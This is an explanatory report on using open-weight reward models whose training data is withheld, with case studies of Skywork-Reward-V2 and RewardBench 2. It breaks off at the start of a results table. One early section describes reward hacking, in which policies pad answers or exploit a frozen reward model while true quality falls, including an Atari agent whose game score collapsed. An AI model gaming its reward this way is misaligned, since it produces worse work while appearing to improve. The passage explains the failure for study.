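# Using third-party reward models when their training data is unavailable

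## What a reward model is and what its weights do not reveal

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score meant to reflect the response's quality. Developers use these scores in the later stages of training a large language model, when it already writes fluent text, to make its answers more helpful, more accurate or safer. A program can check the answer to a sum but not the quality of a condolence letter, and writing an ideal letter as a model answer takes time and skill. People find it fairly easy to pick the better of two drafts, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a review of the field. A reward model is trained on many such choices so that it can score drafts nobody has read.

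Collecting the choices is expensive, so many teams use a third-party reward model. Often the developer publishes the model's parameters, which anyone can download and run, but not its training examples. Such a release is open-weight but not open-data. Users can score any text with the model but cannot look up the examples it learned from. How much that matters depends on how the model learned and on what the user does with the scores.

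### Learning from preference pairs

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt x with two responses, one labeled as better. The label can come from a person, an automatic check against a known answer, or another language model acting as judge. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a test suite for reward models in *RewardBench 2* and also trained their own reward models. They used one set of about 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o and another of about 80,000 pairs selected from existing collections.

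Most reward models have two parts. A large network, the backbone, turns the prompt and response into a feature vector, a long list of numbers. A small final layer, the head, turns that vector into the score r(x, y). To connect scores with labels, developers usually assume a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers response y to response y′:

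p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a wide gap gives a probability near 0 or 1. Training adjusts the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the average over all n pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

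where y⁺ is the response with the better label and y⁻ the other one.

Suppose the prompt asks how long to boil an egg. Response A gives times for soft and hard eggs, response B gives a history of egg cookery, and the labeller picks A. Early in training, the model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.2, the wrong order. The difference is −0.8, the Bradley-Terry probability of the labeller's choice is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17 (using natural logarithms). Training then adjusts the weights to raise A's score relative to B's. Once A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the gap widens to 2, the loss drops to 0.13, and this pair has little further effect on the weights.

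The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give exactly the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from a group at ETH Zurich, makes this point about a constant added to all rewards. It also holds for a constant that differs from prompt to prompt, because the two responses in a pair share a prompt. A score of 1.2 is therefore neither high nor low in itself, and a 5 on one prompt against a 2 on another does not show that the first answer is better. The training supports an ordering of responses to the same prompt, most strongly for responses similar to those in the training pairs.

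When training ends, the developer saves the weights. The pairs shaped them, but the file contains no pairs.

### Selecting and training on the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The user draws N responses from a language model (called the policy), scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but requires N generations for every answer. Malik and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt in their tests.

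Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the standard recipe that Sun and van der Schaar describe, the reward model stays frozen throughout and the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the starting one:

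average reward score − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Both uses search for high scores, which favours good responses and responses whose scores are too high, without distinguishing between them. In a toy model, each response's true quality is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its score is that quality plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The highest score among 16 responses then averages about 2.5, of which half is quality and half is error. With 1,000 responses, the highest score averages about 4.6, and half of it is still error.

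True quality still rises in this example, but more slowly than the score suggests. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to be worse on the responses that the search reaches, and there is good reason to expect that. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from the distribution they learned from. Preference pairs contain responses written by some earlier set of models. Best-of-N sampling with a large N picks responses that are rare even for the current policy. Reinforcement learning goes further, since it can make the policy routinely write responses that it would almost never have written at the start.

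Sun and van der Schaar report, for example, that people tend to favour longer answers and that reward models learn this preference. If the training pairs contained only answers of 200 to 500 words, the model's score for a 3,000-word answer is an extrapolation. If that score is too high, the policy can earn it by padding its answers.

This failure is called reward overoptimization, or reward hacking, in which the reward score keeps rising under selection or training while true quality falls. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games, where the true score is on the screen. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Over time, the model's reward rose and the game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues discuss collecting feedback throughout the agent's training as a remedy, so that people can correct each loophole as it appears.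 A third-party reward model arrives frozen. Its user can train it further on newly labeled pairs, but cannot retrain it on the old and new pairs together because the old ones are unavailable.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) report the standard measurements of overoptimization in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one "gold" reward model to represent true quality, optimized policies against "proxy" reward models, and tracked both scores. As KL divergence increased, reinforcement learning improved the gold score more slowly than best-of-N sampling, and also overoptimized more slowly. Larger policies gained less from optimization but overoptimized about as much as small ones. The KL penalty, which many people treat as the safeguard, raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. This result comes from one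 experimental setup, and a penalty may still help by stopping a run early, but it is at least a reason not to rely on the penalty coefficient β to make up for a reward model of unknown quality.

The amount of training data matters too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports experiments on proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with clean and with noisy labels. For each proxy, it records the highest average gold gain reached before further optimization stopped helping, and it fits that peak with the formula a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The square-root term grows slowly, from about 2.5 to 3.6 as the number of comparisons increases 500-fold from 600 to 300,000. So the useful amount of optimization depends on the training set, though weakly on its size alone. These experiments could locate the peak because they included a gold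 model. A team with a downloaded reward model has only the proxy curve, which may keep rising long after the gold gain has peaked.

### Degrees of access

"Unavailable data" covers several situations, which leave the user with quite different options. There is no standard scheme for classifying them. The table lists four situations that are useful for the cases in this report, from most open to most closed.

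| What the developer provides | What the user can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and code | Whether benchmark questions occur in the pairs; how many pairs cover a topic; how far a new response lies from the training examples; how much a retrained copy differs | How far labellers disagreed, unless the pairs carry several labels each |
| Names of sources, without the exact mixture | Whether benchmark questions occur in the named collections; how a model trained on an approximate copy of the data behaves | Which pairs the developer kept, dropped, relabelled or repeated |
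| Weights only | Scores for any text; feature vectors and gradients; the effect of a new head or of further training | The examples behind any score |
| Scores through an interface | Accuracy on a benchmark; changes in score under rewording or padding | Feature vectors, gradients, and whether the model behind the interface is still the same |

The reward models that Malik and colleagues trained come close to full openness, since anyone can download both of their preference sets. Their ranking also includes Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of downloadable models whose training data the developer has not released, and general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which outsiders reach only through an interface. (Those are language models that the testers prompted to pick or rate answers. They are judges rather than reward models in the narrow sense, but the user's position is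 much the same.)

A list of named data sources can reveal much less than the exact training pairs would. Suppose a user searches the named sources for contamination, meaning overlap between a model's training data and the benchmark that tests it. A match may involve pairs that the developer filtered out before training. Finding no match does not rule out contamination either, because the developer may have added prompts or responses from elsewhere. Searching the exact pairs would at least show whether they contain verbatim copies of benchmark items.

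Having the weights also gives a user much more information than having only an interface. With the weights, a user can see the feature vector that the backbone computes for a response and calculate how small changes in the parameters would affect the score. Most attempts to estimate uncertainty without the training data need either the feature vector or this calculation.

Malik and colleagues ran PPO on the same starting policy with 17 different reward models and tested the resulting policies on nine tasks. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy had different base models, and also when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts from the one used in PPO. The mismatch in base models had the stronger effect. A user who has only the weights can often check for that mismatch, because developers commonly name the base model in the release, but cannot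 check whether the prompts match. Malik and colleagues conclude that a team should use the recipe of the top-scoring reward model in its own training, rather than the finished weights, but the recipe is incomplete without the data.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model's score can be uncertain for two unrelated reasons. One is that labellers disagree. Half may prefer a blunt answer and half a gentle one, and collecting more labels would not remove that split. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little relevant training data and shrinks as more is added. A reward model trained on pairs that included no legal questions has high epistemic uncertainty on a question about leases, even if every lawyer would agree on the better answer.

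*RewardUQ* gives the standard way to separate them. Let Y be the label on a pair, 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses, and let θ stand for the model's parameters, of which many settings may fit the training data about equally well. Then

total variance of Y = variance across θ of the predicted probability + average over θ of the label's own variance

The first term on the right is epistemic, and the second is disagreement. Suppose two settings of the parameters fit the data equally well. If both predict a probability of 0.5, the epistemic term is 0 and the disagreement term is 0.25. If one predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total variance still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic and 0.09 is disagreement. More labels would help a lot with the lease question but not at all with the blunt-or-gentle pair.

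A released reward model is a single setting of the parameters θ. It gives each response a score, which is meaningful only in comparison with another score. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores of two responses into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Where the training data included many similar pairs, a probability near 0.5 may well reflect real disagreement among labellers. Where it included none, the probability is a by-product of extrapolation and could just as easily be 0.95, and the output doesn't show which case applies.

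*RewardUQ* adopts the usual assumption that every response has one fixed true reward and that all the randomness lies in the labels, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. But people differ in what they want, and Sun and van der Schaar warn that a single global reward model may fail to capture this. Some researchers instead build models that predict a spread of rewards for each response. Published training data would not always reveal such disagreement, since a preference pair with a single label doesn't show whether other people would have chosen differently.

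### Why distance from the training data has no direct test

Epistemic uncertainty is greatest where training examples are lacking, so the obvious check is whether a new response is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples the model was trained on. This is a routine calculation when the training data is available. The user runs the training responses through the backbone, stores their feature vectors and measures how far the new response's vector is from them. Without the data, the user can still compute the new vector but has no training vectors to compare it with.

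The weights do not let a user work out what the training data contained, because different datasets can produce identical weights. Suppose a backbone has only two features, accuracy and length, and the head multiplies accuracy by 1 and length by 0. The zero could have arisen because the training pairs contained answers of every length and length had no bearing on the labellers' choices. It could also have arisen because all the answers were equally long, so the length weight never affected the loss and stayed at its starting value of zero. The weights are the same in both cases, so an answer ten times the usual length gets the same score, but that score is a guess unless the training lengths varied. Real feature vectors have thousands of entries, and they come without names like "length".

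Developers ordinarily test a trained model by setting aside some examples before training and measuring accuracy on them. Leike and colleagues describe these held-out examples as coming from the same distribution as the training set, so good accuracy on them does not show how the model performs on data from other distributions. The user of a third-party model cannot draw such a sample anyway, but can measure distance from substitute data, which are examples used in place of the unavailable training set. That distance is informative about the reward model only to the extent that the substitute data resemble the training set.

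## Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model released without its training data

In July 2025 Skywork AI, part of the Chinese technology group Kunlun, released eight reward models under the name Skywork-Reward-V2. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters and the largest have 8 billion. The best two scored higher than every earlier downloadable reward model on each of seven benchmarks. Skywork AI released the models' weights but not their training data.

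### From 40 million public pairs to 26 million

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how they made the training set, SynPref-40M. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, and wrote no prompts or responses themselves. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of these pairs. The labels varied in quality, and most of the work was deciding which ones to trust.

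The first stage covered about a million pairs and took eight rounds. It started from the 80,000 pairs behind Skywork's 2024 reward models. Language models attached five notes to each pair: the kind of task, how objective the choice was, how controversial it was, what a user would want from a good answer, and a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators then used the notes to decide which response was better. They had to check facts with a search engine and could consult chatbots, but made the final judgment themselves. Liu and colleagues call the human labels "gold" and the language-model labels "silver".

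In each round, the developers trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones. For every gold pair they computed p, the Bradley-Terry probability that the model gave to the annotators' choice. They then searched the unverified pool for similar pairs, and took more of them where the model had done badly:

number of similar pairs = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, or 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

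So the search added eight new pairs for each gold pair that the model got wrong, four for a pair with p = 0.6, and one for a pair with p = 0.9. Several language models labeled the new pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples, and the developers combined the models' answers. Language models working alone matched the original human labels 75% of the time on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. The full procedure, with the examples and the targeted search, raised these rates to 93% and 84%.

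In the second stage, the developers filtered the other 39 million or so pairs without human annotators. They used the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified labels. They kept a pair if the second model agreed with its original label and either the first model or the language models agreed too. The whole process left 26 million pairs. The developers swapped the labels on the other 14 million, so that the rejected response counted as the better one.

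People also judged a random sample from this stage and agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the swapped ones. If those rates held throughout, about 3.6 million of the 26 million kept labels and 1.1 million of the 14 million swapped ones would still go against human judgment.

Skywork trained seven of the eight models on the 26 million pairs. It trained the eighth, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, on all 40 million, including the swapped ones. This "40M variant" has the highest benchmark average, 88.6 compared with 85.8 for the ordinary model of the same size and base. But Skywork calls it experimental and recommends it only for research or other non-production use.

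All eight models use the standard Bradley-Terry loss, so their high scores have to come from the data or the base models, and the developers' experiments suggest that data curation is the main reason. When Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on nearly all the popular public preference datasets combined, it averaged 68.9 on the seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. But in tests on an early version of SynPref-40M, which had 16 million pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on just 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier model, which had 70 billion parameters. A team could download the 39 public datasets that the paper names and have much of the text that Skywork started from. It would still lack Skywork's decisions about which labels to keep and which to reverse, which seem to account for most of the gain.

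### What Skywork published and what it kept

Skywork was more open with its 2024 models, publishing both the weights and the training data of about 80,000 pairs. It also named the public datasets it drew on, such as HelpSteer2 and OffsetBias. Other developers used the release heavily. According to Liu and colleagues, 16 of the top 20 models on the original RewardBench share a base model with that first generation or learned from very similar data. Because the pairs were public, an outsider, Nathan Lambert, was able to find that some of them overlapped with RewardBench, and Skywork then issued a corrected set.

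For the 2025 models, Skywork published the weights, code for running them, the training settings and a statistical description of the data. According to the description, information-seeking and coding prompts make up 73% of the data, role play makes up 0.37%, and over 95% of the pairs are in English. Skywork says that no training example was longer than 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) and advises users to stay within that limit. A team that wants to score long role-play sessions in Portuguese can therefore tell that little of the training data resembled its own, but it cannot look up the role-play pairs or see which responses the labels favored.

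The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs when they could not decide which response was better. Contested choices are probably rarer in the training set than in ordinary use, but nobody outside Skywork can see what was left out or check how much rarer they are. Skywork also did not release the human labels, the reward model it trained on them, or its internal test set.

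Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, reported in July 2025 that Skywork had no plans to release the data, and there is no sign that this had changed by the following spring. A copy of Skywork's code repository from April 2026 links to the eight models but not to a dataset. On the Hugging Face page for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reader asked whether Skywork would release SynPref-40M, and the question still had no reply in May 2026. Hugging Face lists one dataset that cites the paper, but the citation doesn't show that it is the training set. Readers could understandably think the data was released, because the developers write in the abstract that they "present" a dataset of 40 million pairs.

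The developers' account of how they made the pairs is also hard to check without the pairs themselves. In the current version of the paper, Liu and colleagues list GPT-OSS-120B among the language models that labeled data in the final stage. OpenAI released that model in August 2025, a month after Skywork released the reward models. Yet the paper's benchmark scores for the 40M variant match those Wang quoted in July. Perhaps the labeling continued after the release and the list covers the later work. If so, the paper describes a somewhat different dataset from the one used to train the downloadable weights.

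### Why teams use it anyway

The obvious reason to use Skywork-Reward-V2 is that building an equivalent takes a long time. Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, or about 100,000 in total. At the developers' estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, the human labeling cost between $8,000 and $82,000, although some annotators were authors who worked unpaid. Many companies could afford this, but few teams want to wait nine months for a reward model before starting the project that needs it. The labeling by language models cost extra, and training took 64 high-end GPUs.

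The developers suggest that a team with $50,000 could collect enough data to match the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Their figures are only a rough guide, because one sample budget spends $25,000 on human labels and $25,000 on 500,000 labels from language models, which leaves no money for the several million automatically filtered pairs it also includes.

The downloadable models also need little computation, which matters because best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both require a great many scores. Wang points out that the 8-billion-parameter model needs about as much computation per score as generating one token. The best previous result on JudgeBench, one of the seven benchmarks, came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which generates thousands of tokens for each judgment. Liu and colleagues also combined the verdicts of all the language models they had used as annotators, including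 large commercial ones. This panel averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, almost the same as the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. A team with little hardware can use the 1.7-billion-parameter version, which averages 75.2, against 73.8 for the best earlier model.

Researchers also have reason to prefer a public model because it makes training methods easier to compare. If two groups test new methods with different private reward models, a difference in results may come from the reward models. Using the same public model rules this out, even though neither group knows what data it was trained on. Popular models then become more popular, because researchers need to compare their results with those in earlier papers.

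Apart from the RewardBench 2 ranking, there are a few published examples of use. Wang ran several of the models to investigate their benchmark scores, and Skywork's team used two of them as rewards in reinforcement learning. By May 2026, Hugging Face listed nine models and one demonstration app that cite the paper, though Skywork's releases could account for eight of the nine models. These counts exclude anyone who uses the weights without tagging the paper. The 2024 generation still has the clearest record of outside use, and other developers could build on its data as well as its weights.

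### Results when the scores train a policy

Wang objected that the developers had not tested whether their models help to train a language model. They have since added a claim about downstream performance to the paper's abstract and reported reinforcement learning experiments in an appendix.

Liu and colleagues trained each of two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with four reward models. They tested the resulting policies on MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of Arena-Hard, four tests in which a language model grades the answers. For comparison, they included supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and the official chat versions that Meta and Alibaba built from the same base models. The table gives averages over the four tests.

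| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 29.1 | 34.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2024 Skywork model (8B) | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2024 Skywork model (27B) | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, V2 model (4B) | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, V2 model (8B) | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Official chat version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

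The new reward models produced better policies than the old ones in both columns, by a wide margin for Llama. Reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce policies of different quality. The 2024 8B model gets 93.1% on the original RewardBench, but the Llama policy trained with it was worse than the supervised fine-tuned one. The V2 4B model gets 93.4%, and its Llama policy scored 6.6 points higher.

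The developers also claim that their policies beat the official chat versions, but this holds only for policies trained with the 8B model. On Qwen, that policy wins all four tests, by between 0.1 and 2.3 points. On Llama, its overall lead of 0.7 points comes from WildBench, where it scores 70.2 against the official version's 64.2. The official version leads on the first Arena-Hard test, by 24.9 to 20.8. The paper's table gives single figures with no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance.

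An outside team might also get weaker results than these. The developers took their reinforcement learning prompts from their own pool of preference data, which avoided the prompt mismatch that lowered results in Malik and colleagues' tests. A team with only the weights cannot do this. The developers also left the 40M variant out of these experiments, although it has the highest benchmark scores and the ones Wang found most suspicious. They report results only for final policies, so it is unclear how much further a team could optimize before quality began to fall.

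The same appendix compares the reward models with human judgments on an internal test set. The 8B model agreed with people 81.2% of the time, GPT-4o 74.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72.1%. This is a useful check on the seven public benchmarks, where many labels came from automatic methods. But neither the test pairs nor the training pairs are public, so outsiders cannot tell how similar they are.

### Possible reasons for withholding the data

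Skywork gives no reason for withholding the training data in either the paper or the repository. Wang mentions "business reasons", but he is speaking of model developers in general. Any explanation is therefore partly conjecture, although the paper contains evidence about some of the usual explanations.

Licences are a common obstacle to releasing a dataset assembled from many sources, since it inherits all their terms. Liu and colleagues say they used only sources whose licences permit redistribution. They also keep separate files that list licence terms, credit each source and explain what later users must do. One would prepare these files for a release, so source licences are probably not what prevented one.

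Privacy looks like a weak explanation too. The developers had a language model scan the whole dataset for personal information. It flagged 28,197 pairs, or 0.07%, and rated 4,739 of them as moderately or highly sensitive. In a second check, more than 93% of those 4,739 contained only indirect identifiers, such as ages or invented usernames. Skywork could delete all 4,739 pairs and barely change the dataset.

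Other companies' terms of use are harder to rule out as a reason for withholding the data. The annotating models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and commercial providers often forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs. Publishing millions of their labels could lead to a dispute. But the paper already names these models, and the released weights were trained on their labels.

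Competition is at least as plausible an explanation. The curated pairs are the valuable part of the project, and a rival who had them could train an equivalent model without spending nine months on labels. After the 2024 release, another company used Skywork's published data to help build INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which scored 95.1% on RewardBench against 94.3% for Skywork's best model. A company could reasonably conclude from this that it had helped its competitors too much. The developers of the InternLM2 reward models also kept their 2.4 million training pairs private.

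Wang hypothesizes that the training data may overlap with the benchmarks. He tested this indirectly by rewording some of the JudgeBench questions.

### Do benchmarks reward secrecy?

Wang's larger complaint is about incentives. Most reward model benchmarks publish their questions with the correct answers, so a developer can raise its model's score by training on them or on close paraphrases. Other people may notice this if the developer publishes its training data, but they probably won't if it publishes only the weights. Leaderboards rank both kinds of model together, so honest developers with open data compete against developers who could be cheating undetected. Wang fears that the open developers will eventually give up.

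Wang compares this to the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $2,000 and half are worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer about $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers then realize that the remaining cars are bad and offer $1,000. In Wang's version, the hidden quality is whether a benchmark score reflects real ability.

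Wang has a stake in the matter because he builds open-data reward models himself. He was first author on *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a 2024 paper that released its preference annotations. His point about incentives is still sound, though limited, because hiding the data does make cheating safer, but his comparison with used cars is weaker.

Unlike Akerlof's buyers, users can download a reward model for free and try it before relying on it. A team with a few hundred labeled pairs from its own application can measure a model's accuracy on them in an afternoon. This test would expose a model that had merely memorized benchmark answers, but it would not show how the model behaves after long optimization, which takes more resources to measure.

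Withholding training data did not lead to high scores before 2025, either. The largest InternLM2 reward model, whose training pairs are unpublished, averages 67.1 on the seven benchmarks. INF-ORM, which drew on public data, averages 73.8, though it is more than three times the size. Publishing data can also help a developer who wants influence as much as rank, since many of the leading models built on Skywork's 2024 release.

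The prediction that open developers will leave has mixed support so far. Skywork went from publishing its data to withholding it, as Wang's theory would suggest, but commercial motives explain the change equally well. In the same period, Malik and colleagues published both of their 2025 preference sets. Two cases over about a year are not enough evidence to settle a claim about the whole field.

The reinforcement learning results are evidence against calling the ordinary 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model a lemon, because training on benchmark answers would not explain why it produces better policies than its predecessors. Its benchmark scores could still overstate its improvement. There are no downstream results for the 40M variant.

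Wang proposes keeping some benchmark questions secret. He also proposes testing reward models by using each to train the same policy, though he expects this to be expensive. His most immediate suggestion is for leaderboards to mark every model as open-source, open-weight or closed. The original RewardBench already flagged models with contaminated training data, but a developer could avoid the flag by not publishing the data.

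## How RewardBench 2 and other benchmark suites score reward models

A reward model benchmark is a set of prompts and responses, with labels for which responses are better. The tester scores every response with the reward model and counts how often the better one gets the higher score. This doesn't require the model's training data, so it is the usual first check on a third-party reward model.

### The first RewardBench

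The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, released the first RewardBench in March 2024. At the time, many developers tested reward models on held-out parts of older preference datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues note in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024) that accuracy on those datasets has a ceiling of 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed. For RewardBench, the researchers wanted pairs of responses with a clear reason to prefer one, such as working code paired with buggy code.

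RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher, and random guessing is right 50% of the time. The prompts cover ordinary chat (358), harder chat questions (456), safety (740), and reasoning in math and code (1,431). The final score also includes several older preference test sets at half weight.

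In some sections, response length indicates which response is the chosen one. The leaderboard's page on Hugging Face lists average lengths for each subset. In one chat subset, the chosen responses average 2,283 characters and the rejected ones 646, so a model that preferred long answers would do well. In a subset of dangerous requests, the chosen responses are refusals that average 597 characters, while the rejected ones average 1,828. The code subsets don't have this problem. For example, correct and buggy Python solutions average 618 and 616 characters, respectively.

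In June 2024 the best model on RewardBench scored 89.0, and INF-ORM later reached 95.1. Top scores are now so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates strong models well. Stanford AIMS's catalog of benchmark results lists it as saturated. Ai2 has frozen the leaderboard and added a warning that many of the top models had been unintentionally trained on contaminated data.

### New prompts in six domains

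Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 as a harder replacement for RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people typed into a chatbot and the WildChat project collected with their consent. Most other reward model benchmarks take prompts from tests of finished language models. The benchmark and the downstream tests may then share questions, which makes it difficult to show that one predicts results on the other. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against 20 widely used tests to rule out this overlap.

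| Domain | Prompts | Why the chosen response is better | How the developers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program tested the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Its answer is correct | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check |
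| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a written rubric requires | GPT-4o applied the rubric, then people checked |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question that the user asked | The construction method, which people verified |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | Manual check |

To produce the rejected responses for Focus, a language model rewrote each prompt slightly, and other models answered the altered versions. One prompt is a request for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and its rejected responses are fluent essays on related subjects, such as the bombings' effect on international relations.

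For Factuality, the developers took some errors from ordinary responses and produced others by instructing models to make subtle mistakes. The errors from ordinary responses were harder for reward models to detect. A little over half the items include deliberate errors, so the Factuality score may overstate how well a reward model detects errors in ordinary responses.

Twenty language models wrote most of the responses, ranging from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to small open models. One of them has deliberately weak safety training and was included because recent models seldom gave the bad answers that the Safety domain needed. The variety also makes the test fairer. On a separate set of 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model. Those built on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same was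 true of Qwen. If Llama had written all the chosen responses, Llama-based reward models would have had an unfair advantage.

### Choosing one response from four

Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one chosen response and three rejected ones. The reward model gets credit only if it scores the chosen response above all three. Suppose the prompt asks for a sentence about a beach without the letter u, and a reward model gives these scores (invented for illustration):

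| Response | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Pale sand meets a calm sea." | chosen | 2.1 |
| "The blue water sparkles." | rejected | 2.6 |
| "Surf rolls onto the shore." | rejected | 1.4 |
| "The beach is full of tourists." | rejected | 0.3 |

If the correct response were compared with each of the three incorrect ones separately, the reward model would get two comparisons right and one wrong. RewardBench 2 instead scores the whole set as zero, because best-of-4 sampling with these scores would have returned the incorrect sentence about blue water.

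Random guessing succeeds on 25% of RewardBench 2 items with one right response out of four, compared with 50% on the first RewardBench, so a score of 60% is a much better result on the new benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2. The change in scoring explains part of that drop. In a toy model where the scores of good and bad responses follow normal distributions of equal width, a reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly ranks the right response first out of four only 78% of the time. Harder questions probably account for the rest of the drop.

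The final RewardBench 2 score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Ties has 102 prompts and Focus has 495, so one Ties prompt affects the final score almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. The small domains also make the final score less precise. If the prompts are a random sample of possible prompts, a final score of 84 has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, and a precise instruction following score of 66 has one of about 7, so small gaps on the leaderboard are weak grounds for choosing one model over another.

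Malik and colleagues scored language models acting as judges differently from reward models. They asked each judge to pick the best of the four responses, and separately to rate each response from 1 to 10, then reported whichever method gave the better result. That is reasonable when nobody knows the best way to prompt a judge, but it gives judges two attempts at a good score while reward models get one.

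The software setup can also change a reward model's score. Many downloadable models produce the score at a special token that marks the end of the text. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes one model whose text-processing settings cut off the last tokens, so the program could not locate the position where it should read the score. A team that downloads a reward model should try to reproduce a published benchmark result before relying on the model.

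### Prompts with several correct answers

The Ties domain contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several equally good answers. Its score has an accuracy part and a margin part. For accuracy, every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one. For the margin, the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scored correct answers. Here are invented scores from two reward models:

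| Response | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Green (correct) | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Violet (correct) | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Pink (incorrect) | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Brown (incorrect) | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Both models pass the accuracy part. Model A fails the margin part because its lowest-scoring correct answer is 0.7 above its highest-scoring incorrect one (3.1 − 2.4), while the scores of its correct answers differ by up to 0.9 (4.0 − 3.1). Model B passes the margin part, since its corresponding figures are 1.3 and 0.3. The final Ties score is a weighted combination of the two parts, though the paper doesn't give the weights.

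The margin matters most in reinforcement learning. A policy trained with model A would gain more by switching from "violet" to "red" than from "pink" to "violet", so it could end up answering "red" every time for no good reason. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest overall score in the paper's table, but 9 of the 20 other models listed score higher on Ties.

### Do high scores lead to better responses?

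Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 predicts the results of best-of-N sampling. They used one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of math, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then scored the responses, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt was selected. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the selected responses. Of the benchmark's domains, Factuality was the best single predictor, and Math was especially good at predicting results in math and code.

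The correlation is strong, but Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak policy. When they tried better policies, the 16 responses were more often all correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less. A team with a strong policy may therefore gain less from a high-scoring reward model than the correlation suggests. Many of the 113 models also came from the developers' own training experiments, and their scores covered a wide range. Correlations tend to be higher over a wide range of scores than among a few leading models.

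The relationship was much weaker in reinforcement learning. The table shows five of the 17 reward models from the PPO experiment described in the first section. The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so their figures are comparable only within a column. The policy, again Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 before PPO.

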